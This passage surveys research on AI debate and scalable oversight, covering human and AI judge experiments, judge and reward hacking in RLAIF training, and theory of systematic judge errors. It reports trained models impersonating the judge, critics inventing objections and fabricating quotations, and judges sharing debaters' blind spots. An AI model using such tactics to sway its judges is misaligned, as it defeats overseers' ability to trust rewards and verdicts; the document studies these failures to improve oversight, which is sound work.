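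Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. A later exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. They also moved less towards that answer overall, typically tripling the odds they gave it during the experiment, while the other group's odds rose about fivefold.

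Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In 40 others, they noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar, or against a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

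They also tested whether a model could learn from the best questioners, which is roughly what amplification needs when a model takes over the overseer's decisions. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's dialogue and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions. No dialogue raised its accuracy from 75% to the target of 85%, although one from a very persistent questioner raised it to 84.9%. That person's long exchanges seem mainly to have given the model more chances to reconsider.

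### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4's actual accuracy was 75%.

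Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, participants had to decide which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's first suggestion was to look up the word that differed between them.

People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). After about 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. Among the first 67 participants, the suggestions seemed to reduce accuracy (72% with them, 74% without, p = 0.027). This did not recur among the other 39, who had different instructions and earned a bonus for each right answer.

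Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

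Some of the rise may have been reasonable. If a judge is 75% sure of an answer, looks for a contradiction and finds none, they should become more confident. How much more depends on how good the search was. Suppose that it would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time and would never count against a right one. The judge should then be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

sure. If the search would expose only 20% of wrong answers, the figure is 79%. A non-expert with 20 minutes to learn some surgery is probably closer to the second case, but may feel closer to the first. The judge in the factoring debate had a similar problem, because one successful check proved almost nothing.

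So the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from biased reading and how much from overrating the search. A comparison with people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help, but only ten people did that. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not ignoring the evidence entirely.

Recchia's team did not test multi-turn debates, and warned against drawing general conclusions about oversight from their results. But they knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten a frontier model that simply chose an answer and argued for it.

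### Experts looking for the flaw

Lack of expertise is only part of the difficulty. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers to hard questions and had experts mark the errors. They then measured how often other experts, and AI models from 2024 and 2025, identified the same errors with nobody trying to persuade them.

| What the judge had to find | Human experts | Best model tested |
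|---|---|---|
| The error in a wrong answer to a hard medical question | 34% (one clinician) | 80% |
| Errors in single sentences about surgery | 85% (majority of three clinicians) | 82% |
| Errors in single sentences about Lojban | 87% (one expert) | 87% |
| The flaw in an argument that misjudges whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| The flaw in an argument that is right about the program for the wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

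The human figures are rough. A panel of clinicians might have done much better than one on the medical questions. Experts often described the same programming error differently, and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which may have favoured some descriptions over others.

The last row matters most for training because a judge who checks only the conclusion would reward these arguments. Experts and models both usually missed the flaw. A debater could therefore win with a false objection to an answer that happened to be wrong, and training would reinforce such objections.

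### Judges who began with a belief

Judges may also have opinions before they receive any advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) grouped human judges by their beliefs about COVID-19 and then had them assess factual claims. Debate between AI systems raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy more among judges with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

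In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each judge first answered a general question about their beliefs, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded some research and lost interest. The judge chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy condition, the judge instead questioned a single copy, which defended either the true or the false statement.

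The five experiments had 507 participants, each of whom took part only once. The table gives the percentage of judges who chose the true statement before and after the advice.

| Condition | Right general belief | Wrong general belief | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Debate (92 judges) | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
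| Debate, then a related question (89 judges) | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 | 50.6 → 58.4 |

Debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = .028 after correcting for multiple tests). Most of the gain came from judges with a wrong general belief, though neither group's change was significant by itself.

The gain looks better than it is because the judges started at 41%, and tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their score to about 50%. They finished with 53 right out of 92, and random guessing would produce a score at least that far from half about one time in six. The debate judges finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy judges, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24 points.

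The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped, because debate mostly changed the minds of judges who were wrong, while consultancy changed minds about equally in both directions. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the true statement. Of the 38 who were right, only 4 (11%) switched to the false one. In consultancy, 41% of the judges who were wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who were right. Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly.

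### Whether the benefit transfers

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. In this condition, a judge might read the debate about the American ban and then answer whether the aircraft in a 2000 accident was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after it (p = 1.0).

That p-value comes from a test of whether 58.43% differs from chance, corrected for the many tests in the study. It doesn't apply to the rise from 50.56%, since the judges answered different questions before and after the debate. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.14, which is still not significant.

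The case for transfer is that judges scored about the same on the related question (58.43%) as on the question they had read about (57.61%). But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which is wide enough to include both complete transfer and none. Judges who began with the right general belief did slightly worse on the related question. The claim may be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it. If the true accuracy is about 58%, an experiment would need around 275 judges to have an 80% chance of telling it from a coin toss, even without the correction.

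### Votes and discussions among judges

Carro's team also grouped individual verdicts in threes and took each group's majority verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant. But individual judges in much the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

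Voting did not remove errors that the judges shared. When most of a group started with the wrong general belief, its majority vote after the debate was right only 41.7% of the time. Discussion didn't help either. When groups of two to four people talked after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### The same debates with AI judges

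AI judges gained less from these debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% after it, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, which was significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably learned little from the debates because they already knew many of the facts from training.

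To imitate prior beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a right or a wrong general belief. Debate reinforced the belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with the right belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the wrong one, so the model seems to have deferred to whatever the consultant argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and with the wrong belief its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate.

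These models may have been role-playing. Unlike a human judge with a wrong belief, they were told to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Models may resolve that conflict in different ways.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably help. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during their discussion. When copies discussed a debate without having to agree, a lone judge with the right general belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered.

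### Which change helps with which failure

Letting judges hear the other side is the best-supported remedy for a persuasive adviser who is wrong. It helped people judging stories and COVID-19 claims, and even fixed arguments for both options seemed to help when GPT-3.5 was wrong about law or surgery. The opposing argument has to be strong enough to compete with the adviser's, which may be why debates between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy in 2023.

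A wrong belief that the judge already holds is harder to shift. Debate helped many of Carro's judges, but those who began with a wrong general belief still finished below chance. Keeping only the most confident verdicts raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but meant discarding almost three-quarters of the verdicts. Panels of judges with different beliefs may also be worth trying.

Trust in a capable AI system is also a prior belief. Recchia and colleagues think a judge should ideally not know which answer the system would give. Designers could hide that answer until the judge has heard both sides, but the judge may guess it. None of these experiments tested whether hiding it helps.

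Missing evidence needs a different remedy, because even an open-minded judge can weigh only what the debaters present. In the story debates, 46% of the judges' errors involved an honest debater who had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33% of the errors, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, before either debater could reply to the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring another round after a change of mind would be an easy way to address some of these errors. Verified quotations also help, since the judge doesn't have to take a debater's word for what the story says.

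The research suggestions in Recchia's experiment were meant to fill the same gap, but they came from the model that had made the mistake. Unlike an opponent in debate, that model was not rewarded for exposing the mistake.

Carro's debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned, and were not trained against these judges. The human accuracy figures therefore measure how well people judge a capable model's ordinary arguments, not the most misleading ones it could learn to make. Wen's results suggest that judges would do worse against a model trained on their approval, at least without an opponent to correct it.

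## AI judges given wrong arguments

Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge is usually another AI system, often a weaker one than the debaters. This judge usually doesn't learn during training, so a debater can try many arguments on it and keep using the ones that win.

Most experiments before 2025 involved no training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two strong models argue for different answers before a judge who lacked the information needed to answer. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the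 judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy on these tasks. So part of the gain in Khan's study probably came from debaters showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* then reported the first clear rise in judge accuracy from training the debaters.

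### One answer, one critic, one verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better reward labels, the "right" or "wrong" verdicts that training would turn into rewards. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and argues why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither role requires the model to defend an answer it considers wrong, unlike many of the consultants in the human experiments.

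The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are right.

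| Debaters | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
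| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, while rejecting correct ones hardly more often. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

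In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge then did about as well as the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues think debate needs both a better critic and a judge who checks, but there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them, so the results don't show which matters more. Debate may also simply work when the models are stronger in general. In June 2026, their paper *When does debate help a weak judge?* added a mathematics task and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

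Rebuttals made almost no difference. The judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw anything after the critic's opening statement. But these critics had not learned to win. They mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented objections, whereas a critic rewarded in training for every rejection has a reason to invent them.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

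A model can learn judge hacking without planning to. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy learns to write more answers like it and to repeat whatever made the judge accept it, such as a confident tone or a skipped step.

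Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but written in a style the judge tends to accept. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 99% of the wrong ones in that style. For simplicity, assume each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

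| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that the judge accepts | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| 36 | 49% | 95% | 45% |
| 60 | 9% | 98% | 9% |

Accuracy rises at first because the ordinary mistakes disappear, but the ratio of stylish answers to right ones grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in every round. The ratio starts at one to thirty, and by round 36 the stylish answers outnumber the right ones. The judge's acceptance rate keeps rising, so anyone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

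The judge accepts each kind of answer at the same rate in round 60 as in round 0, but training has changed how often each kind comes up. An error rate measured before training is an average over the answers an untrained policy writes. A tester who examined 100 of those answers would see about two in the stylish form, and might reasonably conclude that a judge with 90% accuracy was good enough.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, demonstrated the effect in 2026 without training anything. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question and had a weaker model score them. They then calculated what would happen if someone drew n answers at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If there are N answers, ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the chance of keeping the answer with rank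 r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no drawn answer ranks above this one. The second subtracts the probability that every drawn answer ranks below it. With 20 draws from 50 answers, the selected answer is one of the judge's five highest-ranked answers 88% of the time, so the judge's accuracy on those five matters far more than its accuracy on the other 45.

On programming problems, raising n from 1 to 20 increased the judge's scores but lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers. On an earlier set of ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so the answers a weak judge scores highest are sometimes the best ones. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The experiment used only 28 questions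 and selected answers to each one separately, so it could not reveal a trick that works on every question.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the full training process at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task properly. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

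A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further and could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train one comparison model.

They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts carry no information. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then

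MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Like macro-F1, the coefficient gives a low score to a judge who accepts nearly everything.

Without Bob, the judge's coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. About 90% of her solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

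With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and then held steady. The comparison model trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth.

The two-point rise in peak accuracy is small, and less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because they are calculated as if several answers to the same problem were independent. The steady accuracy after the peak matters more. On a task without known answers, nobody could see when accuracy had peaked, so a method that gets worse afterwards is dangerous to use.

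Slower learning may partly explain why Alice's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses. But her accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training and did not fall after that, and late in training she did not show the same hacking behaviour as the Alice who trained without Bob. A run without Bob at the lower learning rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

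Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to hack the judge faster. Asking her for short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly after the peak. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found no clear benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. Its test, which chose among a few dozen answers, may have been too weak, because a policy that trains against one fixed critic for long enough can learn what that critic overlooks.

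Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. The hacking came sooner, and learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They suggest this is because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical technique works on only some. If so, a few questions where hacking works could teach a model to hack many others.

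### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob also trains against the judge, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of his critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers now think debate training produces a hacked judge by default, unless something restricts the players.

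Bob behaved poorly even with the limit. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more when the judge rejected those solutions, and by the end he rarely conceded. He found some real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies matter only if they affect what she learns.

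Alice can learn from a judge whom Bob often fools, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, and that Bob's false objections reduce these figures to 50% and 10%. A right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. If Bob won every debate, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward and Alice would learn nothing about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project, on easier problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. Such a judge might still be useful for training but would be a bad choice for checking answers after deployment.

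Alice's rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. To weaken it, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge easily believed him. Once Alice could reply, her accuracy was nearly as high as in debates with the normal judge, although her rebuttals became accusatory. Rebuttals may have made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues because the critics in it rarely made false claims that needed an answer.

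Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. In training, Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. They regard this as a mild test, because a model that had learned in earlier training to mislead people might not change so easily.

### Why debate stopped improving

Kenton and colleagues tested when the players stopped learning by matching each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%. Neither improved consistently after that, although Alice was still below the 77.3% reached by training on right answers.

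The researchers don't know what causes the limit. In a separate experiment, they kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the right answers. When his reward depended on classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it well. When it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have given inconsistent verdicts or stuck to its first verdict. Bob's knowledge was apparently not the main obstacle, so a better judge might raise the limit.

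The rule for deciding the winner also made the judge's job harder, because Alice wins if her final answer is right, even if her reasoning is wrong. After Bob points out a false step, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is correct. Debate is supposed to spare a weak judge this work by narrowing the dispute to one step.

Kenton and colleagues list several ways their experiment differs from people overseeing a system far more capable than themselves. Their judge and policy have similar architectures and learned from similar data, whereas a person and a superhuman system might misunderstand each other in quite different ways. The experiment also used mathematics, which has definite answers. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive or flattering one on questions about values or taste.

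Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the comparison may be closer if developers use each generation of AI systems to judge the next. They expect this to happen, with people designing the rules of the debate and auditing the results. They also suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Making the judge more capable would then delay reward hacking without ending it.

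### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Suppose that Alice and the judge each answer 80 out of 100 two-option questions correctly, and that the judge accepts Alice's answer whenever they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about four questions, so the judge accepts about four of Alice's 20 mistakes. If they get the same 20 questions wrong, it accepts all 20. The judge scores 80% in either case, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

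*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. The overlap grows with capability and probably comes partly from shared training data. Models from the same developer also often have similar architectures and training methods.

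The set-ups of the 2026 experiments allow such errors. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, each judge came from the same model family as its debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob were the same model, and the judge was a smaller related model. Rewarding Bob for finding Alice's mistakes encourages him to look for them, but he may not recognise those he would make himself. Neither experiment can show how much a judge from another family would help.

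Using unrelated debaters would also create a difficulty, because the proofs for prover–estimator debate assume that both debaters have the same knowledge. Similar debaters with an unrelated judge look like a better combination. The judge would then share fewer errors with the debaters by accident, though training could still lead the debaters to find errors that only the judge makes.

### Chains of judges

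If no trusted model is good enough to judge the newest system, developers could use a chain. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted in turn and oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives a method for estimating the chance that every link holds. If G is the overseer's Elo rating in some oversight game and H is the rating of the system trying to defeat it, the overseer wins with probability

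p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In the paper's model, each rating stays flat until the AI has enough general ability to play, then rises linearly with that ability, and goes flat again when more ability no longer helps. The chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the chances that each link succeeds.

Suppose that the overseer's and the system's ratings in the game both rise point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer loses that advantage and wins 50% of the time. With one model between them, each overseeing the next, each link spans 200 points. The overseer in each link wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. With four links of 100 points, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but all four win only 52% of the time because each extra link adds another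 chance to fail.

In the debate game, two models argue assigned sides for three rounds, and the overseer is a judge who then picks a winner. More capable judges picked the correct side more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, probably because the debater defending the truth improved along with its opponent. The researchers estimated from these trends that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points more capable than the first judge, compared with 9% to 14% in their three other games.

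The comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who guesses at random wins half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. A chain of judges also helps little in debate if the debaters' rating does not change with their ability. The first judge then finds a slightly stronger system as hard to judge as the strongest one, and each further step in the chain can only lower the overall chance of success.

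The 51.7% also depends on little data and strong assumptions. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four datasets, and their most capable model was a version of GPT-4o. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. They prompted the models to mislead the judge but did not train them to do so. The calculation also treats each link's success rate as fixed and independent of the others, but judge hacking would lower those rates during training, and a mistake shared by every model in the chain would pass through every link.

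## Proofs of debate that allow for a mistaken judge

A proof about debate cannot contain a person, so it needs a mathematical stand-in for one. The usual choice is a random function, H. If X is the set of questions that somebody might put to a judge and Y is the set of possible answers, then

H: X → ΔY,

where ΔY means the set of probability distributions over Y. If a judge who was asked whether a hotel is good value would say yes seven times in ten, H returns yes with probability 0.7.

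Computer scientists call such a function an oracle, because a program can consult it without seeing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this model in their work on doubly-efficient debate. A program M follows written instructions and sometimes asks H a question. Each call takes one step and returns an independent answer, even to a repeated question. The debaters may also consult H. This access represents what they have learned about how people answer, and only the calls made to settle a debate use a real person's time.

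H is a lookup table that lists probabilities for the possible responses to each question instead of one fixed response. Nobody has to write the table out, because the proofs work for any H. The theory treats the overseer as simple only in that the answer depends on the current question alone. That question can be a page long, and answering it can take any amount of skill.

The model treats H as a lookup table, so H has no memory and never gets tired. A text that corrupts a real judge might affect every later verdict, but in the model it can only produce a bad answer to the question that contained it. A theorist could include everything that happened to the judge that day in the question, but then questions would rarely repeat, and H's error rate would be very hard to measure.

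The 2024 proofs also take H's answers as the standard of truth. The right verdict is whatever M would return if run in full, so if H is wrong about passports, a perfect debate reproduces the mistake. The proofs limit the effect of small errors by requiring M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every probability in H shifts by at most α, the probability that M returns yes shifts by at most Kα. With K = 5, a judge who leans one percentage point too far towards yes on every question changes the probability of a yes by at most five points. This limit doesn't help when the judge is completely wrong about a few questions.

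### Errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a judge who is completely wrong about a few things. Debate is a way to avoid running the full computation M(H), in which M queries this judge, H. Its safety therefore depends on the claim that M(H) would be safe, which requires M to handle both random and systematic errors. M can overcome random noise by querying H enough times, but if H is systematically wrong about a question, M has to use different questions.

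Suppose, for example, that a judge might face any of 1,000 questions. The judge is always wrong on ten of them, though nobody knows which ten, and is right 90% of the time on the rest. A fragile rule settles whether a passport will arrive in time by asking the judge one question, such as whether the passport office's letter promises delivery by February. If that question is one of the ten, the rule gives the wrong result no matter how many times it asks.

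Under a robust rule, the judge answers 21 different questions, each of which would settle the matter if answered correctly, and the majority decides the outcome. At most ten of the 21 can be among the bad ones, so at least eleven are not. In the worst case, the judge must get all eleven right, and the chance of that is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, if each question is asked once. Asking each question nine times and taking the more common answer raises the chance to about 99%. This takes 189 calls to the judge instead of one, and someone has to find 21 separate ways to settle the same point.

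Irving expects that designers will more often have a fragile program N, meaning that N(H) would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. To make N safe despite H's errors, he assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. In the example, μ gives all 1,000 questions the same probability and ε is 1%.

He then adds a rule to the debate, in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may reject some of the judge's answers and replace them with whatever he likes, as long as the questions affected make up at most a fraction ε of μ. If Alice's statement is false and she is relying on the judge's mistakes, Bob can reject those mistakes. If her statement is true and she has the 21-question argument, Bob can overturn only ten answers, so she still wins. But if her only support is the passport office's letter,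 Bob rejects the judge's answer about it and she loses, even though she is right. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

Bob, rather than the designers, has to find the judge's errors. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited ability, since Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He might be unable to describe mistakes that follow no pattern, although a trained debater would probably also find such mistakes harder to exploit.

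Bob also has to choose his rejections before the argument starts, or he could reject every answer that hurt him. A complete list would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution, which resembles cross-examination in the earlier human debates, is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, as soon as the question appears. Whenever the debate needs one of the judge's answers, the system asks Cliff whether he rejects that question, then resets him so that he can't adapt. It also tests him on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. The weakness is that Cliff must have thought through a great deal in advance. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches of a debate can raise the same question, and he did not know how to divide the allowance of rejections among them.

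### Which questions, and how many errors

The fraction ε depends on which questions it is measured over. The questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge could be very different from the ones people normally face. In the example, the judge is systematically wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but would always be wrong if debaters had learned to steer every dispute towards the ten bad questions. As Irving says, a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make debate safe.

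Designers can read the second distribution off the trained debaters' behaviour, but training keeps changing it. They may not know the first, and using it can make Bob too powerful. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave the analogy of a judge who can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers this judge could give, so Bob could reject all of them. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his rejections after seeing the question, which he does in Irving's protocol.

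Dai also asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many important questions, nobody has true answers to compare with the judge's. Irving gave roughly two options. In some cases, a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and designers who also know μ can compare these with the judge's to get some idea of ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

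The second option measures how much protection the system can have while remaining useful, which may be less than the designers need. If the system stops being useful above an ε of 1% and the judge is wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee fails and the designers can't tell from the procedure that it has. The first option is better, but it will miss any mistake that the larger team shares with the judge.

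Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the whole theory of error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes are mostly random. Manipulation, such as flattery, instead produces errors in a predictable direction. A single number for the share of bad questions can't capture that difference, because a question that was safe may become unsafe once the judge has been flattered for an hour.

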